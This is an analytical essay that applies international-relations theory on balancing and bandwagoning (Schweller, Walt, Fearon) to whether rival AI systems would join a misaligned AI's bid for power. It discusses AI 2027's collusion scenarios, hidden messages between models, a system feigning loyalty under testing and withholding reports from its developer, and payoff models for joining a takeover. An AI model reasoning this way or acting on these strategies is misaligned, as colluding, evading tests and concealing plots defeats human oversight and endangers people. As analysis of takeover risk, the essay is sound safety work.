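In Walt's theory, B's choice depends on how much it fears A. Under Schweller's account in *Bandwagoning for Profit*, B might open its company's network to A in return for a third of whatever A seizes, even if it doesn't fear A at all.

Schweller thought that Waltz, Walt and most of their critics were wrong to treat balancing and bandwagoning as opposite answers to the question of how a state can make itself safe. In his view, a state balances to keep what it has and usually bandwagons to get something it wants. Balancing is expensive, so states tend to put it off until a serious threat forces them into it. Bandwagoning can happen without any threat, as long as the likely winner is willing to share the gains.

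### Why Walt found so little bandwagoning

Walt defined bandwagoning narrowly, as siding with the source of danger, and looked for it in the Middle East and Southwest Asia after the Second World War, where every state faced an external threat throughout. Schweller argued that this choice of cases largely settled the answer in advance. He borrowed the political scientist Arnold Wolfers's image of people in a burning house, nearly all of whom will run for the door, which shows little about what they would do on an ordinary day. Walt's cases left out states that joined a winner to gain land, without any pressure to do so, and aggressors, which also have to choose allies.

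Walt named a share of the spoils as one of two reasons for bandwagoning and gave Mussolini's attack on France as an example. But fear of Germany was not Mussolini's main reason for attacking, so a theory of how states respond to threats does not easily explain his decision.

Schweller proposed a harder test of the claim that states balance, which is to see whether a state balances to protect its long-term security even when nobody directly threatens it. The equivalent test for AI systems is whether B opposes A when A plans to remove only the humans who could switch A off. The safety of a world with many AI systems depends heavily on what B does when A has promised to spare it and give it a share of the gains.

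Walt did have some evidence about rewards, as Schweller acknowledges. He examined American and Soviet aid to the Middle East during the Cold War and found that money and weapons by themselves had little influence on which side a state took. But aid is a modest reward that does little to change a state's standing in the world, whereas a conquered province can change it for generations. A system that bids for control of everything can promise far more than a province. Walt's finding suggests that small rewards rarely win allies, but it is weak evidence about large ones.

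Schweller agreed with Waltz that states bent on maximising power would join the stronger side, but denied that every state cares first about keeping its position. That is the priority of a *status-quo actor*, which values what it holds more than what it could gain by changing the order. A *revisionist actor* values the possible gains more and cannot get them by staying where it is. Earlier realists such as E. H. Carr and Morgenthau took this division for granted.

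### Lions, lambs, jackals and wolves

Schweller expressed the distinction as a formula. Let x be how much a state will sacrifice to gain something new and y how much it will sacrifice to defend what it has, each ranging from 0 to a maximum n. The state's interest is x − y, which lies between −n and n. The state is satisfied if this is negative and revisionist if it is positive. He divided this range into four types of state, each named after an animal. He wrote only about states, so the last column below is an adaptation.

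| Type | What it will pay | What it tends to do | A possible AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lion | A lot to defend what it has, little to gain more | Balances, or passes the buck if it thinks others will do the work | A leading system whose goals the present order serves, perhaps because its training gave it a real concern for people |
| Lamb | Little for either | Gives in, follows the trend or keeps its distance | A small or narrow system that doesn't care what happens after its current task |
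| Jackal | A lot to defend what it has, and even more to gain | Joins the stronger side for a share | A system with millions of users and a secure position that wants resources for a goal of its own |
| Wolf | Far more to gain than to defend | Bids for power, even at the risk of destruction | An ambitious system whose developer is about to replace it |

In Schweller's scheme, the rising system, A, is a wolf. Wolves neither balance nor bandwagon, because they are the ones others join. He compares them to terminally ill patients, who will take great risks because they find their condition intolerable. Lions resist A or hope that another system will. Lambs mostly try to be attacked last. Jackals have possessions to protect, so they avoid risk and act when the odds look good.

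In the earlier example, where A has 35 units of capability and its rivals have about 22 each, A loses if B, C and D are all lions. If B is a jackal and joins A, the two have about 57 against 43, so one greedy rival out of three is enough to make A's side the stronger one. Schweller makes the same point about the international system as a whole. It is stable when the satisfied states are much stronger than the dissatisfied ones, and dissatisfied states band together precisely when doing so would make them the stronger side.

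The formula can give the same score to states that the table distinguishes. A state with x = 1 and y = 2 scores −1, and so does a state with x = 8 and y = 9. The first is a lamb, which barely defends itself, while the second would fight hard for what it has and nearly as hard for more. Schweller's descriptions of the four types rely on both numbers, but his line shows only the difference between them.

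The same goes for positive scores. A system with x = 9 and y = 5 scores 4 because it is very ambitious. A system with x = 4 and y = 0 has fairly modest wants but also scores 4, because it has nothing to protect. A developer could lower the second system's score by giving it something to protect, but the first would probably need different goals.

A more serious difficulty is that nobody can observe x and y directly. Schweller defines revisionist states partly by their willingness to use force to change the order, and the clearest sign of that willingness is that they have already used force. A theorist who classifies states afterward can explain any alliance by calling the joiner a jackal, a weakness the theory shares with Walt's. AI systems may be easier to classify beforehand, because developers can test the same system on thousands of simulated offers. But a jackal that suspected a test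 would have good reason to act as if it would defend the status quo.

### Four ways of joining

Schweller distinguishes several forms of bandwagoning by timing and motive. In *jackal bandwagoning*, a lesser revisionist state makes a deal with the leader, often over spheres of influence, and supports its expansion in return. B might agree with A on which data centres each would take. The lesser state may also want the spoils because they make it stronger and so safer from the leader. Every data centre B gained would make it harder for A to turn on B later.

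A leader that is already stronger than all its opponents doesn't need a jackal's help, but according to Schweller it may still let the jackal take something in exchange for a promise not to join the other side. He calls this "predatory buck-passing", because the jackal free-rides on someone else's aggression as an ordinary buck-passer free-rides on someone else's defence. B could easily keep its side of such a bargain by not reporting what it saw.

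*Piling on* happens once the outcome is clear. States join the winner to claim spoils they did little to earn, or because they fear the winner will punish those who stayed out. If B waited until A controlled most of the world's computing power, B would run little risk, but A would have little reason to reward it.

In *wave-of-the-future* bandwagoning, states join a side because they think it represents where the world is heading. Many poorer countries saw communism this way during the Cold War, and Schweller thinks the Soviet launch of Sputnik won over more of them than military pressure could have. B might similarly come to believe that AI systems will end up in charge, whoever leads them there. Language models learn from text that contains many such predictions, so the idea would be familiar to them.

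The last form is the *domino effect*, in which one change sets off others among closely linked states. AI systems could be more closely linked than any states have been. If ten thousand copies of B run on the same weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves), an argument that persuades one copy to defect will probably persuade most of them. B's developer could then lose every copy in an afternoon, whereas a government that loses a province to a rebellion might keep the rest.

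Schweller argued that rewards work better than threats, since a partner forced to join will desert at the first opportunity. He thought that Napoleon and Hitler both ruined their bids by attacking states that had been content to go along with them. A rising system that had learned this lesson would make generous offers and as few threats as possible, which would also make it harder to recognise as a threat in Walt's sense.

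His claim that bandwagoning rarely involves costs doesn't apply well to AI systems, because B's developer could discover the plot and retrain or delete B. That risk depends on how closely the developer watches B and on whether C or D would inform on it. Human control therefore makes joining A riskier, even where it couldn't stop A directly.

### Sociopaths, colonisers and the division of the spoils

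Some writers on AI risk make claims close to Schweller's without using his terms. *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, part of the online companion to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, responds to proposals to have AI systems watch one another. It describes an imaginary city of sociopaths nominally governed by a few children. The sociopaths begin in factions that fight each other, which suits the children. The children also use a chest of treasure to reward any sociopath who informs on a plot. Yudkowsky and Soares think the children will stay in power only until the sociopaths can take the chest.

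Many developers hope to use AI systems to work out how to build a superintelligence that reliably does what people want. If this succeeded, misaligned systems would never get another chance at the universe's resources. Yudkowsky and Soares liken this to asking the sociopaths in their comparison to complete a ritual that would make the children rulers forever and leave the sociopaths "only a pittance". As the ritual neared its end, the sociopaths would look especially hard for ways to collude, seize the resources and split them among themselves.

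The ritual is the strongest part of the argument because it doesn't require B to be unhappy with its present situation. B may have plenty of computing power and interesting work today, but if it expects to lose them for good next year, its position is worth much less, and even a cautious system has reason to act before the deadline. In Schweller's terms, y, the value of the status quo, falls as the deadline approaches, and a lion with misaligned goals could turn into a jackal even if its goals stay the same.

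The comparison also depends on several assumptions. It makes every inhabitant a sociopath, but the outcome might be quite different if one adult in five cared about the children. It treats the moment when the sociopaths can take the chest as decisive, but rewards for informers might expose several plots before then. It also has the children offer only a pittance. Nothing in the story prevents them from offering the sociopaths a much larger share for completing the ritual, though the sociopaths would have to believe the offer.

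Yudkowsky and Soares cite evidence that current AI systems can send each other hidden messages even when different developers trained them. If they can, A could make its offer to B without either developer noticing. But C could also use hidden messages to warn D, so they would help defenders as well as conspirators.

In *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, Thane Ruthenis, a blogger on AI risk, uses a story to explain why AI systems might bargain more easily with one another than with people. Two industrial nations arrive in the territory of a pre-industrial tribe. They hate each other far more than they dislike the tribe, so a member of the tribe offers to help one of them trap the other in return for protection. But the two nations talk to each other constantly and to the tribe only occasionally. Before the tribe's next meeting with them, the nation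 that received the offer hints at it to score points in some other argument with its rival. The rival works out what is happening and makes a better offer, and the two conspire against the tribe without either needing to feel any loyalty to the other.

Humans are in the tribe's position. A and B could exchange thousands of proposals while a committee at B's company was still reading the first. Ruthenis thinks the two systems might also be able to agree on more exact terms, by designing a successor whose goals are a weighted mixture of theirs and handing their resources to it. People couldn't safely join that agreement because they couldn't check whether the successor shared their values. If they could, they would presumably have built an aligned system already. The systems would also have no reason to include people, since each extra party would reduce everyone else's share.

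Ruthenis gives a good reason to expect AI systems to leave people out of whatever they agree on. But fast, precise bargaining would be just as useful to B, C and D if they wanted to agree on how to defeat A. The argument shows that the systems could make a deal against humans, but not whether B would gain more from a deal with A than from one with C and D. B would gain more from A only if A could offer something B wants that the others can't.

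A reader who commented on the post expected two blocs. Systems that cared somewhat about people could naturally rally around that concern, as the Allies rallied around democracy in the Second World War. The thoroughly misaligned systems would then form a second coalition out of necessity, and would probably fight each other if they won. The commenter rejects Ruthenis's premise that none of the systems cares about people. Which of them is right would depend mostly on how well training had worked.

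### The deal in *AI 2027*

The best-known portrayal of such a bargain is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen et al., 2025), a fictional scenario of how superhuman AI might arrive. In one of its two endings, called "race," an American company named OpenBrain keeps using a system despite signs that it is misaligned, and that system builds a successor, Agent-5, to serve its own ends. By 2028 Agent-5 is far more capable than any human. Its Chinese rival, DeepCent-2, is only mildly superhuman, but it understands what Agent-5 is doing because it would do the same given the chance. Although their goals differ somewhat, the two systems agree to support each other's interests against humans.

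Each system then helps convince its own government that the other country is building terrible weapons, and the arms race that follows puts factories and robots under the systems' management. In 2029 the systems propose a peace treaty under which Consensus-1, a new system they design together, will replace them both. The public believes Consensus-1 will want America and China to flourish, but it is a compromise between the two misaligned systems' goals. In 2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons. The story doesn't include the relative weight Consensus-1 gives each set of goals, so DeepCent-2's share is unknown.

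In the "slowdown" ending, people bring the American system under control. The Chinese system makes a deal there too, but with an American system that serves people, and it betrays the Chinese government. The weaker system therefore goes along with an AI takeover in one ending and helps prevent one in the other. In both, it sides with the stronger AI system, as Schweller would expect of a jackal.

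In the AI Futures Project's sequel, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), OpenBrain has two close American competitors. Its misaligned system, Agent-4, expects OpenBrain to discover it and shut it down, so it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy. The leading Chinese system, Deep-1, secretly questions the copy and decides to co-operate, and the two form a single entity of several hundred thousand instances. Deep-1 becomes much more capable with Agent-4's help and takes the name Deep-2.

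Deep-2 and Agent-4 later put their chance of taking over the world at about 10%. They then threaten Elara-3, an American system that is loyal to people, with the conventional and biological weapons they have gathered. They offer to leave Earth alone in exchange for most of the rest of the universe. Elara-3 agrees to terms that give Deep-2 50% of space, Agent-4 25%, and the United States and its allies 25%. Deep-2 gets twice as much as Agent-4 because it has more computing power and the trust of the Chinese government.

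These terms look odd given a 10% chance of success. The sequel explains them by the two sides' different attitudes to risk. Elara-3 wants to avoid a war that would kill a great many people, and it would rather have a smaller share for certain than gamble everything. Agent-4 and Deep-2 expect the United States to overtake them if they do nothing, so they place little value on merely surviving and would take almost any gamble for control of whole galaxies. On these assumptions, a wolf can collect most of the gains even if it is unlikely to win, because it is the only party prepared to lose everything.

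Only one of the bargains in the sequel is bandwagoning. Deep-1 joins Agent-4 for gain, without being threatened, although Agent-4 is then a few copies running on Deep-1's servers and is stronger only in ability. Elara-3 never joins the bid, but reports the offer to the White House and makes concessions to end the danger. Its response is closer to appeasement.

None of this is evidence about what real AI systems would do. The scenarios' writers decided how the systems behaved, although they drew on about 25 tabletop exercises for *AI 2027*. The sequel's author admits the final agreement could as easily have broken down into a world war, and that he chose to have it hold largely because that was easier to model. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead writer of *AI 2027*, says he hadn't thought carefully about two misaligned systems co-operating in such circumstances before he read the sequel.

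The stories show what the argument needs to assume. DeepCent-2 was the only party that understood Agent-5's plans, and it could have told the Chinese government, which already feared misaligned AI and had good reason to reward a warning. *AI 2027* mentions DeepCent-2's misaligned goals but does not work through this alternative. The deal makes sense only if DeepCent-2 expected very little from a future under human control.

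### What an AI system has to lose

Schweller's theory predicts that B will join A if B is revisionist, so B's choice depends largely on whether AI systems have a stake in the present order. A person who dislikes the way society works usually still has savings, a family or legal protections that a revolution would put at risk. An AI system has no property. Companies own the hardware it runs on, choose its work and retire it when something better comes along, all without giving it a say. If B's goals also differ from its developer's, retraining may remove the only thing it cares about. On this view y is close to zero for most AI systems, and even a modest ambition would make them revisionist.

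The argument for joining is strongest for a system that expects to be replaced soon, because it gains nothing by waiting. It is weaker for a system whose position is improving. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 makes no dramatic attempt to escape, because its developer will keep trusting it with more responsibility as long as it seems well behaved. It owns nothing, but its place inside the company is worth protecting. Such a system might turn down A's offer because it expects to do better on its own, and might even report A to earn more trust. That would help people in the short run but leave them with a more powerful system to deal with later.

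The answer also depends on what counts as the system. Individual copies of Agent-4 don't mind shutdown, because copies routinely start and stop as they work, but the collective tries to preserve itself and extend its influence, as human organisations do. A single copy of B may be a lamb while B as a whole is a jackal, and A would presumably try to negotiate with whichever part of B could act for the rest.

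A system that owns nothing can still have something at stake. If B cares about its users, or about people in general, it stands to lose whatever they would lose, so its y could be very high even if it has no possessions and no interest in its own survival. Developers hope to instill this kind of care through training. It would make B a lion, though not out of self-interest like Schweller's lions. People who think AI systems have little to lose usually assume that this training has failed.

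Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of advanced AI, expects AI systems to differ in their values and split along many lines, as humans do, rather than form one side against people. If a system escaped from an American company and went to work for North Korea, it would be an enemy to some people and an ally to others. Future conflicts might then be between mixed groups of people and AI systems. On this view, war comes less from differences in values than from the failure of the institutions that normally keep the peace, since agents who want different things can live together under law for a very long time.

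Something similar happens in the sequel to *AI 2027*, where more than a dozen governments refuse American terms and begin to use Agent-4, partly because they fear that the United States will leave them behind. In Schweller's terms, some of them seem to be lambs looking for protection. But their decision also shows that a mixed coalition might be worth little to its human members, since Agent-4 uses the governments' trust to get control of their weapons.

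Barnett's reply weakens the idea that all AI systems would line up together, but it leaves open whether they would share one interest that cuts across their differences. Human groups disagree about religion, land and money, and no outside party can switch them all off. Developers, however, can retrain or delete every AI system they control, whatever its values, and A could base its whole appeal to B, C and D on this. Even if AI systems did split along many lines, a misaligned B might be indifferent between the side that contained its developer and the side that contained A, in which case a small share of the gains would be enough to win its support.

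### Giving AI systems something to lose

If B is revisionist because it has nothing to protect, people could try to give it something to protect. Peter Salib, a legal scholar, and Simon Goldstein propose giving AI systems basic legal rights, such as the rights to own property and make contracts. A system that could earn and keep money would lose that money if it joined a power bid that failed, and might lose it if the bid succeeded and the new ruler ignored human law. The system would also have a lawful way to achieve some of its goals.

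Schweller's formula shows how this could work and what its limits are. Suppose that B has x = 6 and y = 1, so x − y is +5 and B is something like a wolf. If its rights and savings raise y to 4, the result falls to +2. B is still revisionist, but it is now a jackal with something to protect, and it would wait for better odds before joining A. It becomes a status-quo actor only if y exceeds x. Lawful trade might lower x, because B would gain less from taking by force what it could buy.

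Joining A would also mean trading human partners for A. People think more slowly than B, and they have centuries of experience with contracts and courts. A thinks as fast as B and has just shown that it will betray those who trusted it. After a successful bid, B would depend on A's goodwill. A selfish system with a reasonable income under human law might well decide that this was a bad trade.

The proposal has three weaknesses. Rights are worth something to B only if it believes that people will respect them, and a legislature can repeal them. Governments could also respect B's property while its developer kept retraining it, so a system that mainly feared losing its goals would need protections that Salib and Goldstein's critics would be much more reluctant to grant. Finally, B could spend its earnings on computing power, which would make it stronger whether it stayed loyal or joined A.

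Human checks and balances also rely on limits that AI systems may not share. A person who wants great power needs the co-operation of many others, who can refuse or raise the alarm. A system that can copy itself needs fewer helpers, so people would have to notice almost every secret attempt to expand. Trade would also restrain AI systems less once they could build and run their own factories and power stations, because they would need less of what people sell.

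Rights would matter least to the systems at the ends of Schweller's range. A lamb that doesn't care about property gains nothing from a bank account, and a wolf that wants the whole universe will not settle for one. If B is a jackal, between those extremes, rights could make a difference, but A can promise B the same rights and income that people give it, plus a share of what A takes from people.

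## How odds, timing and the size of the share decide the choice

Whether B accepts a promise like that depends on what B already has, how much A offers, how much B trusts the offer and who is likely to win. A small model with invented numbers illustrates how these four things combine. None of the writers discussed here proposed it.

Let s be B's current share of everything it values. A offers B a share b in return for help. B thinks A would keep this promise with probability k, which depends on whether A would still have a reason to do so after winning. A's bid succeeds with probability pJ if B joins it and pR if B resists. A rival on the losing side gets nothing.

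If B joins, it collects only if A wins and then pays, so joining is worth pJ × k × b. If B resists, it keeps what it has only if A fails, so resisting is worth (1 − pR) × s. B therefore does better by joining whenever

k > (1 − pR) × s / (pJ × b).

Suppose B holds a share of 0.10, A offers it 0.20, and A has a 70% chance of winning with B's help and a 40% chance against its resistance. Resisting is worth 0.6 × 0.10, or 0.06. Joining is worth 0.7 × 0.20 × k, or 0.14k, where k is the chance that A keeps its promise. B therefore joins if k is above about 0.43, so it might join even if it thinks A is slightly more likely than not to cheat it.

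B's choice depends heavily on what it has to lose. If B holds only 0.01, it joins if it sees a 4% chance that A will deliver what it offered. If B holds 0.30, resisting is worth 0.18, and B would refuse even if it trusted A completely. When k is 0.5, A would have to offer more than half of everything to win it over. Like Schweller's y, s includes the people B cares about as well as what it owns.

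### When one rival's choice changes little

B is *pivotal* here because its choice of side noticeably changes A's chance of winning, but many systems would not be. Suppose instead that A's chance is the same whatever B does, and that B still holds 0.10 and has an offer of 0.20.

| A's chance of winning | B joins if k is above |
|---|---|
| 40% | 0.75 |
| 50% | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.06 |

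As A's prospects improve, B needs less trust and a smaller offer to join. If A has a 90% chance of winning and k is 0.5, B will accept anything above 0.022, less than a quarter of what it has now. B is then trying to save something from a likely defeat, as Walt's bandwagoners do, rather than to make a profit, as Schweller's do. The same system could join for either reason, depending on the odds.

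Joining can therefore snowball. Suppose seven small systems each hold 0.01 and are each offered 0.02 to join A. The most trusting puts k at 0.8, the next at 0.7, and so on down to 0.2. A starts with a 40% chance of winning and gains five points from each system that joins, and each system ignores its own small effect on the odds. At first a system needs a k above 0.75 to join, so only the most trusting one does. That raises A's chance to 45% and lowers the threshold to 0.61, so the next one joins too. In the end six of the seven join, and A has a 70% chance of winning. But if the most trusting system had put k at 0.7, none of them would have joined.

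*Bandwagoning for Profit* contrasts two pictures of the world that lead to opposite policies. In the bandwagoning picture, everything is so closely connected that small local upsets cascade into large ones. In the balancing picture, the world consists of many separate regions that correct themselves, so a prudent power commits itself only where its central interests are at stake. The bandwagoning picture lay behind American containment of the Soviet Union, and Dean Acheson used it in 1947 to warn the cabinet about what might follow the loss of Greece. People defending against A would also have to choose between these policies. In the example, keeping one gullible system loyal also keeps five others from joining A, so protecting it is worth far more than its own strength suggests. If the systems had all put k at 0.3, the same effort would have achieved nothing.

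Large rivals have a different problem because each needs the others to resist too. Suppose A has a 40% chance of winning if B, C and D all resist, and a 90% chance if even one of them joins it. Each rival holds a share of 0.10, A offers it 0.20, and it puts k at 0.3. If B expects the other two to resist, resisting is worth 0.06 and joining is worth 0.054, so B resists. If B expects either of them to join, resisting is worth only 0.01, so B joins too.

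The same three systems, with the same goals and the same offers, could therefore all resist or all join. B resists only if it is more than 88% sure that both C and D will, which means about 94% sure of each if they decide independently. A may be able to win B over without a more attractive offer, by making it doubt that C will resist. Giving the three a way to confirm one another's intentions might help the defence as much as extra computing power would.

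### Neutrality, the cost of fighting and the choice to wait

The model leaves out what B loses by fighting. If B resists, it uses up resources and gives A a reason to attack it before the others, so B needs less trust in A to join than the formula implies. Joining may require little of B if A wants only a password, but a lot if A wants B to attack C.

The model also leaves out neutrality. A neutral B keeps what it has if A fails, and gets whatever A chooses to leave it if A wins. If B's resistance would barely change the odds, B would lose something by fighting and gain almost nothing, so it will probably stand aside and leave the resistance to others. By the same reasoning, A has little reason to offer much for help that makes no difference. Small systems would probably get small offers, and those that joined would do so mainly for fear of ending up on the losing side.

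A would have much more reason to reward a pivotal rival, even for doing nothing. *Preventing Enemy Coalitions*, an article in *International Security* on this practice among states, argues that the "wedge strategies" most likely to have significant effects use concessions and other inducements to detach potential opponents and make them neutral. For AI systems, this would require less of A than an alliance, because A would not have to share its plans with B or rely on B's competence.

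B can also postpone its decision. Savic and Shirkey, in *Uncertainty, Threat, and International Security*, use formal models to argue that states are more tempted to delay balancing than to leave it to others. Waiting may reveal whether the threat is real, and it puts off the definite burden of balancing. In the 1930s the French in particular understood the danger from Germany, but both Britain and France hoped that rearmament would let them confront Germany more successfully in 1940 than in 1936 or 1938.

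Delay made some sense for Britain and France because they expected to get stronger. It is much riskier if A is growing faster than its rivals. In the first example, a B that puts k at 0.3 resists, because 0.3 is below the threshold of 0.43. Suppose B waits a month, and A's chances improve to 60% if B resists and 80% if B helps. The threshold falls to 0.25, so B now joins, even though it trusts A no more than before and A has offered it nothing extra.

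The political scientist Robert Powell (1999), in *In the Shadow of Power*, uses game theory to examine three responses to a threat: a state can move more of its own resources into defence, try to settle the dispute by bargaining, or ally with others. He argues that many common claims about how threatened states behave fail when worked through as formal models. The simple model above leaves out the first two responses and has B choose once between two sides, with the odds fixed in advance. B might do better to harden its own servers, or to bargain with A without joining it. Savic and Shirkey draw on Powell for the point that a state will balance only if it expects dealing with a threat now to take fewer resources or be more effective than dealing with it later.

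Shifting odds can also lead to an early fight. Powell (2004) summarises a result that he and fellow political scientist James Fearon had each shown: war can follow when military power is shifting rapidly and states cannot bind themselves to an agreement. If B expects to be helpless in three months, it has a reason to attack A today, even if A has done nothing to B and would prefer to negotiate.

Savic and Shirkey find that uncertainty about a rising state's capabilities causes more trouble for potential balancers than uncertainty about its intentions. If B knows how strong A is, it can work out how much defence it would need if A turned out to be hostile. If B is sure that A is hostile but doesn't know how strong it is, it can't tell how much defence would be enough. In the simple model, uncertainty about intentions is uncertainty about k, and uncertainty about capabilities is uncertainty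 about pR. Stolen servers make pR hard to estimate, so keeping track of who controls the world's computing power might help a coalition more than trying to work out A's intentions.

They also expect states to bandwagon more readily when geography cuts them off from possible allies and when they depend economically on the rising state. Bandwagoning is less likely when states belong to international organisations with other potential balancers, partly because this gives them a place to co-ordinate. An AI system could suddenly become totally dependent on a rival in a similar way. If B runs in a data centre that A has taken over, B gains almost nothing by resisting, whatever C and D do.

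### A level of power at which others give up

In the simple model, rivals become steadily more willing to join as A's chances improve. Walt instead expected resistance to grow up to a point and then fade. Fiammenghi, in *The Security Curve and the Structure of International Politics*, argues that a state's security rises, falls and then rises again as its share of the world's power grows.

The first two parts of this curve follow Waltz's point that weakness invites attack and great strength provokes opposition. Fiammenghi calls the turning point the *security threshold*. Beyond it, a state's allies fear its control more than they fear their common enemies, so some leave, and neutral states side against it. If the state keeps growing, it eventually reaches an *absolute security threshold*, where no coalition could defeat it and the others have little choice but to bandwagon. Scholars sometimes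 call this upper limit the *unipolar threshold*, because the system then has one dominant power.

Fiammenghi puts the lower threshold at about one-third of the system's military resources. He takes this figure from the political scientists Jack Levy and William Thompson, who found that European great powers tended to balance against a continental power once it held roughly that share. He puts the upper threshold at 50% in principle, because the rest combined are then no stronger than the leader, and at about 45% in practice, because alliances are hard to organise. He admits that the one-third figure may look rather arbitrary and says that further research should adjust it.

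These figures come from the history of states, and nobody knows whether they apply to AI systems. Levy and Thompson also found that states rarely balance against leading naval powers. They concluded that other states fear a dominant land power because of what it is, but fear a naval power because of how it behaves. It is unclear which an AI system would resemble. One that was useful everywhere and occupied nobody's territory might reach a 45% share without alarming anyone.

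Speed is another difficulty. Fiammenghi's curve relates power to security and does not include time, although he notes that balancing can fail if a state rises too quickly for the others to respond. In the earlier example, where only A grows, A would go from one-third of the total to 45% in less than three months if it grew 20% a month, and in less than three weeks if it grew 20% a week. The period when a coalition would have both a reason to form and a chance of winning could end before its members agreed there was a problem.

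Fiammenghi also warns against counting how many states take each side. Many small states joined Napoleon, while Austria fought him almost alone in 1809. But Denmark and Saxony could do little to affect France's security, and Austria, Britain and Russia could do a great deal. The six small systems that joined A in the earlier example matter only because each added five points to A's chances. If each had added a tenth of a point, the six together would have added only 0.6 points.

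In an undergraduate thesis, *Revisionist Economic Prebalancers and Status Quo Bandwagoners*, Campbell (2014) objects that Fiammenghi does not discuss how different tiers of states react to a dominant power. Campbell argues that a dissatisfied great power too weak to challenge the leader will build up its economy until it can. A rival AI system might likewise serve A while preparing to overthrow it. But this strategy depends on a later chance to act, which a successful bid for power removes. A would presumably also watch for such preparations.

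### The race between attack and defence

All of this assumes that capable rivals exist when A makes its bid. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask whether they would, using their Lag-Attack-Defense model of a race between the first very capable system, A, and the second, B.

The model uses four lengths of time. *Takeoff time* runs from when a system is created until it is acting for itself and can plan an attack or a defence. *Lag time* is how far B's development trails A's. *Attack time* is how long A then needs to plan and carry out an attack that would permanently disempower B. *Defence time* is how long B needs to protect itself against such an attack.

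A can attack, at the earliest, after its takeoff time plus its attack time. B can finish its defence, at the earliest, after the lag, its own takeoff time and its defence time. Because the model gives both systems the same takeoff time, it cancels out. A ends up as the only powerful system if

attack time < lag time + defence time.

B therefore has to be faster than A. If A needs ten days to attack and B needs eight to defend itself, B survives only if it starts less than two days after A.

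Nobody knows these times, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein show how to turn rough beliefs about them into a probability that A wins. In their example, someone expects the lag to last months and an attack or a defence to take days, with the defence taking about half as long as the attack. That person might give a probability of 0.70 to the lag being longest and the defence shortest, 0.20 to the lag being longest and the attack shortest, and 0.02 in total to the defence being longest. A wins in all of these cases, so its chance of winning is at least 0.92. The remaining 0.08 is for cases where the attack takes longest. A wins some of those too, for instance when the attack takes ten days, the lag lasts six and the defence takes five.

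The 0.92 depends entirely on the beliefs used to calculate it. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein provisionally defend beliefs of this kind with an argument from cybersecurity. If a system has many hidden flaws, and the attacker and defender each have the resources to find one, the defender is safe only if both happen to find the same flaw, which is unlikely. A defender that can find nearly all the flaws is much safer, so the advantage may shift toward defence as both sides invest more. Very capable AI systems might be able to invest that much, in which case defence time could be shorter than today's experience suggests.

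Slowing everyone down can also help B. In one of their examples, A's attack takes 100 units of time, while B's defence takes 50 after a lag of 51, so A wins by one unit. If scarcer resources make both attack and defence take half as long again, A needs 150 units and B needs 126, including the same lag, so B finishes first. Limits on computing power might therefore protect a system that is behind, even if they apply equally to both.

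B's chances improve further if there are several rivals, because A has to beat each one before that rival can defend itself, and must divide its resources among the attacks. If A is not sure that it is ahead, it also has to worry that another system will strike while it is preparing, so it has more reason to build defences than to attack. These points suggest there would be fewer bids, but they give little indication of which side the rivals would take once a bid had started.

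The model can't be used to answer that question, because it assumes that AI systems will never avoid a conflict by bargaining. In the simple model above, this means k is zero, so joining is worth nothing and B resists whenever it has any chance at all. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein defend the assumption by arguing that B has no reason to make concessions to A, since A would still gain by attacking afterwards. They accept that A might keep a bargain if it had a lot to gain from trade, which they think would make it more likely that several systems survive.

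That would not necessarily be good for people. If A and B divided the world between them and left humans with nothing, the result would still count in the model as an outcome with several surviving systems, the kind that Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein generally consider safer. The deal between the American and Chinese systems in *AI 2027* is an example until the two replace themselves with a single system.

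Bargaining also matters most when the race is close. If A can finish its attack long before B can defend itself, A has no reason to offer B anything. But if B's defences will be ready in time, B can resist and A cannot win alone, so A has a reason to bribe B to help or stay neutral.

### What a gap of a few months means

Suppose that B trails A by three months, the shortest time Millidge gives for training a new model, and that A's attack would take two weeks. In the Lag-Attack-Defense model, A wins even if B could defend itself instantly, because the lag is longer than the attack. On these figures, a lead that looks small to the companies involved would be enough for A to win.

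But the model treats B as helpless until it has finished its takeoff, whereas a real system three months behind the leader would already be running on thousands of servers and could be used to find and repair flaws in its developer's network. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein recommend this kind of head start on defence. Thieves could also shorten the lag to almost nothing by copying the leading system's weights. On the other hand, if a developer used its best system internally for months before releasing it, comparisons of public products would make its lead look smaller than it was.

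The same lead in months is also a larger advantage when progress is faster. Suppose B, C and D are equally capable and three months behind A, and that a coalition's capability is the sum of its members', as with Fiammenghi's shares of power. If capability doubles once a year, A is about 19% more capable than each rival and has 28% of the total, which is below the level at which European states began to balance. If capability doubles every three months, A is twice as capable as each rival and has 40% of the total, so the three can beat it only by staying together. If capability doubles every month, A is eight times as capable as each rival and has 73% of the total, so even all three together could not stop it.

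## Whether the rising system would pay the share it promised

The simple model's result depended heavily on k, the chance that A keeps its promise. B would help before A won, but A would give B its share afterward, when it no longer needed B and nobody could make it share. This is a *commitment problem*, in which a promise fails to persuade because its maker will later be able, and tempted, to break it.

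War destroys lives and property, so there should always be some division of whatever is in dispute that both sides prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon explained that rational leaders may still fail to find one because they bluff about their strength or don't trust each other to uphold a deal. He showed that this lack of trust, called a commitment problem, can cause a war even if both sides know each other's strength and motives perfectly. So A's promise can fail without any deception, because B may see that A will want the share back once it is strong enough to take it.

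Invented numbers can illustrate Fearon's argument. A and B share an income of 1 a year forever, and each values next year's income at 90% of this year's, so the whole stream is worth 10. A has a 30% chance of winning a war this year and an 80% chance from next year on, and a war would cost each side 1. Fighting now is therefore worth 6 to B and 2 to A. Both would prefer a permanent split that gave B 70% of the income, which would be worth 7 to B and 3 to A. But next year B would accept as little as 10% rather than fight, so A would take the other 90%. Even if A gave B all of the first year's income, B could expect only 1.9 in total, so B attacks now and both end up worse off than under the permanent split.

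B attacks because, as Fearon puts it, it fears the peace it will have to accept once A has grown stronger, not because it expects A to attack later. A successful power bid would leave B even worse off, since A could then beat it with almost no losses and B would get only what A chose to leave it.

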